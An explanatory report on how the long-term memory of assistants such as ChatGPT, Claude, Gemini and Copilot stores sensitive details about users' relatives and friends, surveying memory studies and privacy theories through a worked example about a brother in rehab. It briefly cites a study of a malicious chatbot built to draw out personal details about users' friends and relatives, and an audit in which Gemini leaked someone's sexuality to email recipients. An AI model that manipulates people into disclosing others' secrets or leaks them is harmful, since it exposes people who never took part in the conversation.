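# Sensitive Details about Friends and Family in AI Assistants' Long-Term Memory

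## How does a remark about someone else end up in an assistant's memory?

An AI assistant's long-term memory is information it carries from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all have some form of it, mainly so that users don't have to repeat themselves. But users also talk about friends, relatives and other people, and sometimes share a sensitive detail, meaning a fact about someone's health, sexuality, legal trouble or personal crisis. The person mentioned takes no part in the conversation and may never learn that it happened.

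The language model inside an assistant produces each answer from its context, which is the text of the current conversation plus whatever the surrounding software adds. The model does not learn during a chat, so without a memory feature, it starts each new chat with nothing from earlier ones. A memory feature adds text drawn from earlier chats to the context, and the model can then answer as if it remembered them.

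An assistant's memory works in three steps: writing, retrieval and use. In the writing step, the assistant selects something from a chat to keep. In the retrieval step, it brings some of the kept material into a later chat. In the use step, that material affects the answer, whether or not the answer mentions it.

### From a chat to a note

The simplest form of assistant memory is the saved memory, a short note about the user stored separately from the chat it came from. OpenAI's February 2024 launch post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, includes an example of a remembered fact about someone else. A parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and when the parent later wants a birthday card for her, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

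Users ask for some saved memories. Others come from proactive remembering, where the system stores a detail without a request because it rated the detail as useful. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, covers both. Proactive remembering involves some interpretation. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how the reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has since treated a dislike of lentils as a standing fact.

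Chat-history memory, which ChatGPT gained in April 2025, is context the assistant draws from past conversations without a fixed list of notes. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, told Axios that the first version of ChatGPT's memory worked like a notebook for jotting things down, and that the 2025 expansion made memory more automatic.

A month after that change, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a prompt that gets ChatGPT to print what it has gathered about a user, along with much of his own long result, in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. One part listed his technical interests over nearly a year of chats, and another gave his home as Half Moon Bay, California, which he had mentioned several times in conversations about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. The model produced this printout itself, so it may not match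 the stored text word for word. Nobody had to mark any of those remarks as worth keeping. A worry about a relative that someone mentions every few weeks would form the same kind of pattern.

OpenAI has since moved further in this direction with what it calls improved memory, which continually updates a broad summary of relevant context. The itemised list of notes is now the "legacy" version, though some users can switch back to it. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files in the user's library and on connected apps such as Gmail. A cousin's diagnosis could therefore reach ChatGPT through an aunt's email, without the user typing anything about it.

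### From the note to a later answer

Outsiders have had to guess how ChatGPT retrieves information from past conversations. Willison first assumed that it searched old chats for relevant passages. He changed his mind after reading an investigation by Johann Rehberger, who concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary and inserted it at the start of every new chat. Two months later, Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, still thought a search was more likely, because ChatGPT's answer about her personal life did not fully match her list of saved memories. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT does not search the history for every response, but looks for context when that is likely to improve the answer.

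The design matters to the person mentioned because a summary included in every chat makes a brother's illness available to every request, even one about a spreadsheet. A search should retrieve it only when it is relevant to the new request, though that depends on how well the system judges relevance. Joshi worried that a private medical disclosure in one chat could end up in a work email drafted in another, and she found no reliable way for users to prevent this. In August 2025, OpenAI added a partial fix, a project-only memory that keeps a project's chats separate from the rest.

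Use is the step users notice, if they notice any. Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large background sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he had not requested. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the photo's setting and that he had mentioned being in the town before. A model's account of its own output is weak evidence, but the town was also in his summary, so the explanation is believable. The picture shows the result of all three steps, since the system had stored where he lived, brought it into an unrelated chat and put it on a sign.

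A remembered detail can change an answer without appearing in it. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details such as location or dietary preferences when it writes a web search query. A user who sees only the results is unlikely to trace them to a remark made months earlier.

### What the user can see and delete

ChatGPT gives users several controls, and OpenAI is open about their limits. The memory summary is a high-level view that the user can read and correct. It may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", so a relative's illness may be missing from it even though ChatGPT still has access to that information. Another control, Sources, can appear under an answer and list the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it, but this list may also be incomplete.

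ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is easy to misread because it reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting the chat, file or email that holds it. Someone who selects it after an awkward reminder about a friend's breakdown will see fewer mentions of the breakdown, but the record of it will remain.

Fully deleting a fact takes more work because it may be stored in several places. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then to remove the information from the summary, other chats (including archived ones), library files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat may not delete the saved memory. Even after a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

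Turning memory off does not delete past chats, so ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

Users who think of it beforehand can avoid most of this by using a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories. A temporary chat can still draw on existing memories unless the user picks the unpersonalized setting before starting. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and memory can then use it.

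### How Claude, Gemini and Copilot differ

Claude stores its notes by topic, in short files that the user can open, edit or delete. It used to summarise conversations after they ended. Now, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it adds to memory during the chat, without the user having to say "remember this". Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, so notes about relatives are an intended part of the product. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. A user can switch memory off for a single chat, but that chat stays in the history, where a later search can still find it. Incognito chats stay out of both memory and chat history, though Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says the company retains them for 30 days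 by default.

Gemini also builds on past chats, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from them to personalise the user's experience. The user can view and edit a memory summary where one is available, or start a temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours. Gemini can also draw on an unusually wide range of other sources. Through a feature called Personal Intelligence, eligible users can connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube, and Google promotes the result as "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To remove a detail that came from a connected app, the user has to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app, since either could supply it again.

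Notes can also move between companies. In *Make the switch*, Google invites people to ask their old assistant for a summary of what it has stored and to paste it into Gemini. One of Google's examples of what carries over is a sibling's name.

The consumer version of Copilot saves key details from conversations by default wherever Microsoft offers the feature. Users control what it remembers mostly through chat, by asking "What do you know about me?" and then telling Copilot to forget a particular item. They can also use the settings to delete everything.

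The assistants differ most in what happens when a user deletes the original chat. Google tells Gemini users to delete a chat if they want to stop it from being used for personalisation, and Microsoft gives similar advice for consumer Copilot. In Claude, memory entries from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them separately. Microsoft says the same is true of saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work.

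### Maya, Dan and three possible notes

Suppose a user called Maya writes: "My brother Dan is back in rehab after his arrest, so help me plan Mum's 60th without alcohol."

To plan the party, the assistant needs only the occasion and the rule about alcohol. Maya's message also includes Dan's name, his treatment, the arrest and, in the word "back", a hint that he has been in rehab before. These details explain her request, but she could have got nearly the same help without them. She included them because that is how people talk when they ask for help.

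When the system updates its memory, it could keep the full fact, only the practical consequence, or nothing. The table shows what might follow if Maya asks for a Christmas dinner menu some months later.

| What the system writes | Text of the note | The Christmas menu |
|---|---|---|
| The full fact | "Maya's brother Dan is back in rehab after an arrest." | Probably no alcohol. The answer may bring up Dan's rehab or his arrest. |
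| Only the consequence | "Family dinners are alcohol-free." | No alcohol, and nothing in the note about Dan. |
| Nothing | No note | May include wine, so Maya has to explain again. |

The full fact is the most useful of these in some respects. An assistant that knows the reason might also leave out the rum in the pudding, or hesitate to suggest alcohol-free beer. But the full fact goes badly out of date. Dan may finish treatment and the police may drop the case, while the note still lists him as in rehab after an arrest until Maya happens to mention the change.

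The consequence-only note avoids most of that by leaving Dan out, but it generalizes too far. Maya asked for one party without alcohol, and the note makes that a rule for every family dinner. This is a fairly minor mistake, since Maya can correct it in one sentence.

Even if the assistant writes no note about Dan, the original chat is still in Maya's history, where an assistant with chat-history memory or a search function may find the rehab and the arrest. To keep these details out of later chats, Maya would have had to use a temporary chat or stop the assistant from drawing on her history. Which of the three notes a real assistant writes will depend on its provider's rules for sensitive topics and on how well the system follows them.

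If Maya had written about her own time in rehab, the stored words might be almost identical, but she would have chosen to tell the assistant. She could also open the summary and correct the note once she had finished treatment, or delete it if she regretted sharing it. Dan made no such choice, and he may not know that Maya asked for help with the party at all. He cannot see or correct the note because every control described above is inside Maya's account. If the note is wrong about the arrest, his only practical remedy within these products is to ask his sister to fix it, and he would first have to find out that it exists.

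## How much do assistants store about people other than the user?

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from ChatGPT users who downloaded their data and gave it to researchers. Until recently, the download included chats and saved memories, which ChatGPT writes with an internal tool called "bio". Each memory appeared alongside the message that led to it, so researchers could see what ChatGPT had kept and check whether the user had asked it to.

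### What researchers found in saved memories

The only direct count of notes about other people comes from a blog post, Kiran Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (2026). About 1,200 ChatGPT users donated their data, and 766 of them had saved memories, 12,112 in total. Garimella had GPT-5 check each memory for identifying information about a real person other than the user. It flagged 703 memories (5.8%). These came from 205 users, or 27% of those with any memories, who had three or four such notes each on average.

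About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, such as wanting short answers. The notes about other people included children's names and ages, a spouse's employer, an ex-partner's behaviour and a doctor's recommendations. The post doesn't break these notes down by type, and the total counts a child's age the same as an ex-partner's behaviour, though the ex-partner probably has more reason to object.

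Only 0.6% of all 12,112 memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them. The rate could be higher for memories about other people, since a parent might well tell ChatGPT to remember a child's allergy.

Garimella describes the work as a first pass and says it may contain errors. It took him a few hours with AI coding tools and cost less than $10. He spot-checked some of the labels but gives no error rate for the one marking memories that identify other people. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged 2% of the memories that identified nobody else, about 230 of the 703 flagged memories would be mistakes. It may also have missed some that did identify others, which would make the true count higher.

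The donors are not typical users either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) reports that they were recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Two thirds are men, and the median age is 25 in India and 24 in Pakistan. An older group would presumably say more about spouses and children. People whose chats covered painful family matters may also have been less willing to sell their whole history.

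*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied fewer memories but checked their labels more carefully. The participants were 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Of these, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in total. To find out whether the user had asked for each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that". They found such a request for only 4% of the memories and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

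They then had GPT-4o compare each memory with the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of the memories and special category data in 7%. Special category data, such as health and sexual orientation, gets stricter protection under Article 9 of the GDPR. Health information appeared in 61% of the memories with special category data, or about 4% of all memories. But 54% of participants had at least one memory containing special category data.

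Two of the researchers also labelled 100 of the memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average, so the 7% figure is rough.

It also doesn't separate users from other people. The labelling instructions in the paper's appendix describe each memory as "a note about a person" and require the type of data, a reason and a quotation, but not whose data it is. A user's depression and her brother's depression would therefore both count toward the 7%.

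Zaman and Hoque's newer study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), has a similar gap. They looked for health information in memories from what appears to be the same group of donors that Garimella used. They count 7,051 entries, probably because they combined notes from the same conversation. They report that 41% of entries contained health disclosures, but most of these were details such as age, gender or occupation. The 41% figure also fits poorly with their own risk scores, since they gave 82% of entries the lowest score, which their scoring guide reserves for text with no personal health data.

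The study's count of stigmatised conditions is more useful here. It found 135 entries, or 1.9%, about mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or substance use. But the labelling model, Meta's Llama 3.3, had instructions to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result belonged to the user unless the user explicitly said otherwise. If someone pasted in their father's test results without explanation, the study would misattribute the father's illness to the user.

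| | Garimella | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 12,112 from 766 users | 2,050 from 65 users | 7,051 from 766 users |
| Labelling model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Identify someone other than the user | 5.8% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sensitive, by the study's own definition | 0.7% "highly sensitive" | 7% special category data | 1.9% stigmatised health conditions |
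| User asked for the memory | 0.6% | 4% | 4.6% |

The figures for sensitive memories differ so much mainly because the studies define "sensitive" differently. Garimella's 0.7% represents 84 memories about topics such as addiction, trauma, domestic violence or a mental health crisis, while the GDPR category includes any health condition, as well as religion and political opinion. All three studies found that ChatGPT wrote at least 95% of memories without an explicit request, so their figures for requests are closer than they look.

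### Notes that are both sensitive and about someone else

None of the three studies gives the share of memories that are both sensitive and about someone other than the user, which would be the most useful figure for this report.

Sensitive memories about other people probably make up more than 0.4% (about 49) of the 12,112 memories. That figure comes from multiplying the share of memories about other people (5.8%) by the share that are sensitive (7%), which assumes that memories about other people are no more likely to be sensitive than the rest, and they almost certainly are. People often bring up a brother because something is wrong with him, and a chat about code rarely involves either a relative or an illness.

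If all the sensitive notes and all the notes about other people fall within the 35% of memories that go beyond preferences and projects, and the two are unrelated within that group, the estimate rises to about 1.2%, or 140 memories. A stronger link would raise it further. Based on the two rates alone, the answer could be anything from zero to the full 5.8%. Even these limits are uncertain, because the rates come from different users and different labelling models.

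GPT-5 has already labelled every memory for special category data and for information about other people, so Garimella could probably produce a better estimate by counting the memories with both labels. The 84 highly sensitive memories in his data would also be worth reading individually, because a note about domestic violence, for example, usually involves at least two people.

Even that count could miss many of the notes that matter most here, because his label is based on identifying information. The memory "User's brother is bipolar" contains no name, address or employer, so GPT-5 might not flag it. Yet anyone who knows the user, and knows that she has one brother, can tell who it is about. In the example of Maya and her brother Dan, GPT-5 should flag the note that gives Dan's name and mentions his rehab and arrest, but not "Family dinners are alcohol-free", which reveals nothing about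 him. It might or might not flag "User's brother is in rehab".

How the data was prepared may have made this worse. According to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same group of donors, a script on each donor's computer removed names and email addresses before upload. The script missed some names, since Garimella found names in 14.6% of memories. But where it removed a friend's name, the remaining note would have looked less like information about an identifiable person.

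Errors in the other direction are also possible. Dash and colleagues print one memory in which someone's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The user had asked ChatGPT for a more interesting job than travel writer, so this person is probably a character in a story. A model labeling memories about real people other than the user has to distinguish such characters from actual friends, and a single sentence of saved memory may not contain enough information to do so.

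### How much users say about other people

Saved memories are a small selection of what users type. Chat-history memory can draw on much more of it, so it matters how often users discuss other people in their chats. The evidence on this is also indirect.

Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed the larger collection of chats from which the 80 users above were drawn. Users revealed personal data in 35% of all conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health, job searches or email drafting. The share for email is high partly because users include names, some of which must be the recipients'. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports personal information in 34.5% of donated messages, including messages about relationships and health. Neither paper breaks these figures down by whose information it was.

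*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) used a model to search two public collections of chatbot conversations for personal disclosures, but instructed it to include only disclosures about the user. The collections contain a lot of fiction, and the researchers didn't want to record an invented character's sex life as a real person's private information. This restriction makes sense for a study of users' own privacy, but it also leaves real relatives, friends and ex-partners out of the count.

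Users seem to bring up other people partly because they want advice about them, which is hard to get without sharing some details. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 39% had told AI things they would not tell another person.

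These percentages apply to a group that the Imagining the Digital Future Center estimates is 27% of American adults who use the internet. The people in this group who seek such advice would be about 14% of online adults, and people outside the group may seek it too. The survey also asked people what secrets they share with AI. The center's published list of answers includes "I discuss how much I despise my supervisor" and "Romantic relationship issues and just general stuff". Most of the secrets in the list seem to be the users' own, but we can't calculate a rate from a set of quotations.

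A little evidence suggests that users think about whose information they are sharing. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), some students treated sensitive information differently depending on whom it belonged to. This comes from a handful of participants, so it doesn't show how often users leave out a friend's secret.

### Why there are so few numbers

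Few researchers have studied people whom users only mention to an assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built for one user that end up involving other people. It identifies 118 distinct risks and records who was involved in each, making 123 entries because some risks involved more than one kind of person.

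In 100 of the entries, the other people dealt with the assistant directly, for example by sharing an account or exchanging messages with it. Another 15 entries mostly involved bystanders whom a microphone or camera had picked up. Only eight, or 6.5%, involved people who, like Dan, appeared solely as information in someone else's emails, files or conversations. Just six of the 58 studies covered such people, and several of those were about AI agents that get the information by reading a user's mailbox or documents, not from a remark in a chat.

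Chen and colleagues caution that their counts don't measure how often a risk occurs in real life. The small number is better evidence of what researchers have chosen to study. Their search also concentrated on academic work, so it would probably have missed a blog post like Garimella's. Some newer research deals with information that concerns several people, but it measures other things. *IDP-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests whether models recognise that sharing something would also expose other people, and doesn't count what an assistant has stored.

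There is even less evidence about assistants other than ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque looked for a memory field in their own Claude and Gemini exports and found none that they could compare with ChatGPT's. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of several assistants' memory, tested Gemini for leaks about third parties, but only as a proof of concept.

Repeating the ChatGPT studies may now be difficult too. They all examined the itemised list of saved memories, which is no longer ChatGPT's default. According to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT's data export no longer seems to include memory entries. Researchers could ask donors to copy out the newer memory summaries instead, but those may be incomplete.

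## Does the person mentioned have a claim over what is remembered?

Maya's brother Dan has no control over the notes in her account, but he may still have a claim over the details about him. Leaving his legal rights aside, he has a claim if his wishes give Maya, or the company that runs her assistant, a good reason not to share, keep or use those details. Whether they do depends partly on whether we consider the moment when Dan tells Maya, when Maya tells the assistant, or when the assistant uses the detail months later.

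### A notebook that answers back

One could fairly say that Dan has no claim. His relapse is part of his sister Maya's life too. She may have driven him to the clinic, and she is planning a party around his relapse. People have always sought advice about their brothers from friends, priests and advice columnists, mostly without asking the brothers first. Maya already knows about the rehab, so if the assistant brings it up at Christmas, it's hard to see who is worse off. On this view, an assistant's memory is like a private diary, which hardly anyone thinks Dan is entitled to read.

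*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares today's assistants to the journal that people used to keep in a drawer. Using an assistant as a notebook may even help Dan. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (Chiu and Foote, 2026) describes a user of the companion chatbot Replika who said they talked to it when they didn't want to burden anybody else with their problems. If Maya takes her worries about Dan to a chatbot, she may not take them to their cousins, who would tell other people.

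But unlike a paper notebook, a chatbot can ask how you're holding up. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One thought people accidentally reveal even their medical history when they get caught up in a conversation, especially a spoken one. The study was about users' own information, but a sister upset about her brother could easily say too much about him in the same way. A notebook also contains only what its owner decided to write down, whereas ChatGPT creates most of its saved memories without being asked.

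Maya doesn't have sole control over who sees the stored conversations. According to the OECD essay, courts in many countries may be able to make a provider hand over conversations, and grieving families have already read through the chats of relatives who died.

Even if only Maya sees the note, it could still hurt Dan. Suppose in spring she asks whether to lend him the deposit for a flat. An assistant with "back in rehab after an arrest" in its context may well advise against it, and Dan could miss out on the loan because of a relapse he has since recovered from. Maya might have refused anyway, since she remembers the rehab too. But she also knows how he has been doing lately, and the assistant has that information only if she mentions it.

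### What Dan expected when he told her

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management starts earlier, when Dan decides whom to tell. *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* (Petronio and Reierson, 2009) sets out its six principles. People believe they own their private information and so have a right to control it. They control it with their own rules about who may know what. Once they tell someone, that person becomes a co-owner who shares responsibility for the secret. Ideally, the two then agree on who else may hear it. People often skip that conversation or handle it badly, so the arrangement can break down, which Petronio calls boundary turbulence.

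Petronio and Reierson describe a confidant's responsibilities as "fiduciary", a word more often used for trustees. The CPM Center goes further in its summary of the theory, saying that people who share private information expect to keep total control over it.

Suppose Dan rang Maya from the clinic and said, "Don't tell anyone, I'll talk to Mum myself." A few days later she typed her message about the party. Whether she broke the rule depends on whether a company's software counts as "anyone", and they almost certainly never discussed that. Many people would feel it doesn't count, because no human was listening.

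Chiu and Foote's interviews with 15 users of companion chatbots help explain the feeling. The interviewees were often very open with the chatbot but wary of the company behind it, even though the company also received every message. These users were talking about their own secrets, so we don't know whether they would take the same care with a brother's.

EBSCO's reference article *Communication privacy management theory* counts corporations among those who become co-owners of private information when someone shares it with them. That would make Maya's provider a co-owner of the news about Dan, with a duty to work out rules with him. The provider has no practical way to do this, because it doesn't know how to reach Dan, who is unaware that it has the information.

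Human co-owners aren't very reliable either. Petronio and Reierson cite a study of how parents share medical information about their children. Other relatives were the most likely to tell others about a child's condition without the parents' permission, and they seem to have thought this was fine. Clear rules can help. Petronio and Reierson also cite a study in which stepfamilies had less conflict when they had agreed on how information should pass between the two households. Dan could ask Maya to keep him out of her chats, though he might not think to.

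The theory is especially useful for long-term memory because it allows rules to change with a relationship. Petronio and Reierson give the example of divorce, after which a couple can't keep using the rules they had as spouses. A woman who asks an assistant how to support her husband through a breakdown is acting as his confidant. Two years later she may be his ex-wife, using the same assistant to draft a letter about custody, and its memory will still contain the note about his breakdown from when he trusted her.

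But the theory mainly describes what people believe about their information. Dan may feel that he owns the news of his relapse, and Maya may feel just as strongly that the worst week of her year belongs to her. The theory predicts that they will clash but doesn't establish which of them is right.

It is also less useful if Dan never confided in Maya. If the police rang her, or she found him drunk in her kitchen, he didn't choose to confide in her and they had no agreement to break. Much of what people tell assistants about their relatives is probably something they saw themselves or heard from someone else.

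### Which norms governed the telling?

Contextual integrity is the theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, so it avoids the question of who owns the information. Helen Nissenbaum (2004) used it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain how surveillance can violate privacy even in public places.

In a later restatement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) says that sharing information about other people is not wrong in itself, but it has to suit the setting. One of her examples is close to Maya's case. If a good friend tells others the details of your troubled marriage, you feel angry or disappointed because the friend has broken a norm, whether or not anything worse comes of it.

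For Nissenbaum, a full statement of a norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender shares the information, such as confidentiality, the subject's consent or a legal requirement. Changing any of the five can turn an ordinary exchange into a violation. The table applies these parameters to Maya and Dan, assuming he told her in confidence.

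| | Dan tells Maya | Maya asks about the party | The assistant helps with Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dan | Maya | The assistant, using its memory |
| Recipient | Maya | The assistant and the company that runs it | Maya |
| Subject | Dan | Dan | Dan |
| Type of information | His treatment and his arrest | The same, in half a sentence | Whatever the note says, which may be out of date |
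| Transmission principle | In confidence | In exchange for help, under the provider's terms | Automatic, because the system judged it relevant |

The biggest change comes when Maya tells the chatbot. A company then receives the information, under its own terms instead of a promise between siblings. Maya can't easily argue that she was only passing it on in confidence, as she might have if she had told a close friend. The 300 respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) on average disagreed that their chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private.

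In the Christmas column, the information only returns to someone who already had it, so it looks harmless by comparison. But Maya gave it for one party and the assistant is now using it for something else, and the five parameters don't include purpose. Nissenbaum writes that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a parameter for use, and that she is increasingly persuaded. She was thinking of companies that acquire data by buying the firm that holds it. Assistant memory seems like another good reason to add the parameter, because a note can affect Dan without revealing anything new to anyone.

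Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise between different people's interests. A new practice that breaks a norm may still be justified, so she compares it with the old one by asking whose interests each serves, which ethical and political values are at stake, and what the setting is for.

Medicine is her main example of that last question. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can endanger others as well. Similarly, if Dan discovers that his sister Maya's assistant has a record of his arrest, he may tell her less, and the next time he is in trouble she may find out too late to help. But Maya can also help Dan better if she is free to ask for advice.

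On this analysis, what Maya shared in the chat is fairly easy to justify. She had a real need, even if she gave more detail than it required. Keeping the full fact for months is harder to justify, because the note about alcohol-free dinners would meet most of the same need.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) mainly objects that someone else could apply the same theory and reach a different answer. A new technology has no settled norms, so whoever applies the theory has to choose an older setting to compare it with. For instance, scholars once compared search engines with public libraries, where sharing a reader's history would normally break the rules.

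Maya's assistant could be compared to a diary, a friend, a therapist or an email provider. If it is like a diary, Dan has no complaint. A friend may know about the rehab but should keep quiet. Therapists routinely write down things about their patients' relatives, but under professional duties that a chatbot doesn't have. An email provider stores whatever its customers type. Diamantis, a legal scholar, expects companies with good lawyers to persuade courts to accept whichever comparison suits them, so that the theory would gradually shrink the privacy it was meant to protect. Diamantis proposes no replacement and concedes that every other theory may be worse.

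Nissenbaum's 2019 article gives a partial answer. She had come to think that one can assess a new practice without comparing it to an older one, by mapping the five parameters and then weighing the interests, values and purposes directly. The lawyers would then have no comparison to choose. The weighing would still take judgement, though, and two careful people could disagree about how much Maya's convenience is worth.

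Diamantis also cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. In a family that shares personal news freely, for example, the established norm does little to protect a nephew who has told only one aunt that he is gay.

### When one person's privacy is in another's hands

Interdependent privacy means that one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. The standard example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose personality quiz on Facebook also collected data about its users' friends. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, and the company obtained data on an estimated 87 million.

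Research on this usually concerns contact lists, photos and location data, but some of it applies well to assistant memory. In work that *IDP-Bench* reviews, Liu and Biczók treat the improper storage of shared data as a separate risk from improper sharing. By that distinction, the note about Dan could be a problem before anyone else reads it.

*Perceived information sensitivity and interdependent privacy protection* (Wirth, Maier and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea of sensitive information to cover bad consequences for other people. This matters when Maya types "my brother is in rehab", because the disclosure poses very little risk to her, and a measure of her own risk alone would rate it as fairly harmless.

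In Kamleitner and Mitchell's framework, a person who protects someone else's information must first realise that they are passing it on, then recognise that it belongs partly to someone else, and finally respect that person's rights. *Exploring interdependent privacy* (Franz and Benlian, 2022) uses a story about a traveller called Ada to illustrate how easily people miss the first step. When Ada asks a stranger to recommend a place to stay, the stranger first demands her father's name, phone number and photo, and she refuses. But she might well let a booking app copy her address book, including her father's details, with a single tap. Maya is in a similar position because she thinks of herself as planning a party.

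Franz and Benlian tested the framework on 330 Instagram users in the EU. They showed each participant a screenshot of Instagram asking for access to the phone's contacts, and asked how they would respond. Of those who saw the normal prompt, 18.7% said they would allow access. Another group saw a version with a red warning that listed the data involved, such as contacts' phone numbers and birthdays, and had to tick a box confirming that their contacts had agreed. In this group, 7.9% said they would allow access. The paper reports a 62% reduction, which is the fall in the odds of allowing access. The share of people who would allow it fell by about 58%.

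*IDP-Bench* describes the result as evidence that people disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences, but the warning didn't mention consequences. It told people what they were about to share and whose it was. The tick-box may explain much of the result, because most participants presumably hadn't asked their contacts and would have had to lie to tick it. Participants also answered the questions about realising, recognising and respecting after making their choice, so some of those answers may be justifications.

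The choice was also hypothetical, and people lose almost nothing by refusing to share a contact list. Maya would have lost just as little by leaving out the arrest, so a warning at the right moment might have persuaded her to do so. A warning would be less useful to someone who wants to know how to talk to a brother about his relapse, because that person has to mention the relapse.

Warnings also put all the responsibility on the user. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that some participants revealed personal details about friends or relatives without those people's knowledge. It recommends aiming protective measures at developers and others in a position to act, so that users don't carry the full burden.

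Interdependence doesn't settle whose choice should prevail, though. Almost everything that happens to Maya involves somebody else, so if all those people had a veto, she could hardly describe her week. Asking for consent can even be dangerous, for example when a woman wants advice about a violent husband.

By these arguments, Dan has a weak claim against the chat and a stronger one against the note. When Maya wrote her message, she needed help, and some of what she said about him was relevant. By Christmas, all she needs from it is a rule about alcohol, while Dan has as much reason as ever to want the rest forgotten, and perhaps more if he is well again.

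### Health, sexuality, legal trouble and crises

The strength of the claim also depends on what the assistant remembers. None of the studies above tracked what happened to people after a relative's assistant stored information about them, so the evidence of harm comes from related settings and is limited in places.

Users are most likely to have a stake of their own in details about health. Some conditions run in families, so a mother's diagnosis may be relevant to her daughter's risk, and the daughter can reasonably want her assistant to remember it. Carers have an even more practical need. A man who manages his father's medicines shouldn't have to type out the list every time he asks about side effects, and an assistant that forgets one of the medicines could give him dangerous advice.

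Health information usually causes harm only when it reaches the wrong people. Nissenbaum mentions discrimination, shame and lost job opportunities among the dangers privacy advocates have raised. Petronio and Reierson cite research finding that people living with HIV most wanted their immediate family to have access to their test results and least wanted people outside the family, such as employers, to have it. This gives some support to letting a son's assistant remember what medicines his father takes, provided the information stays there. Dan's rehab is also health information, but Maya has less reason to have her assistant remember it because she isn't managing his treatment.

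When the detail is someone's sexuality, their family may be the very people who shouldn't find out. One of the details Gemini leaked to email recipients in *FORGETMENOT*'s test was that someone had come out as gay and had then been estranged from their family and disinherited. A friend's colleagues might all know he is gay, but he could still lose his home if his parents heard about it, and he could go to prison in a country where gay sex is a crime. The user may not know which of these situations the friend is in.

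A disclosure also cannot be undone. For this reason, *InferPriv* (2026), which tests what assistants give away when they reply to messages on a user's behalf, counts any reply that lets the recipient work out a sensitive attribute as a violation. Deleting the note later would not help a friend whose parents already know. An assistant also seldom needs to know a friend's sexuality for a later task. The detail would be useful if Maya wanted help choosing a card for two grooms, but by then she would have been invited to the wedding and could mention it again.

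Accuracy is in question more often with legal trouble than with the other kinds of detail. An arrest isn't a conviction, but anyone who reads only Maya's note is likely to assume that Dan did something wrong. Users may also have the facts wrong or hold a grudge. Someone in a custody dispute may tell an assistant that their ex is a fraudster, and the assistant doesn't hear the ex's account.

Nissenbaum argues that people can still object to how court files are shared even if the files are already public. When the files were on paper, people had to go to the courthouse to read them. Putting them online changed who was likely to see them and on what terms. By the same reasoning, a public record of Dan's arrest doesn't make it appropriate for an assistant to bring up the arrest whenever Maya asks about her brother. This is an argument about norms, and Nissenbaum doesn't measure how much harm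 such records do.

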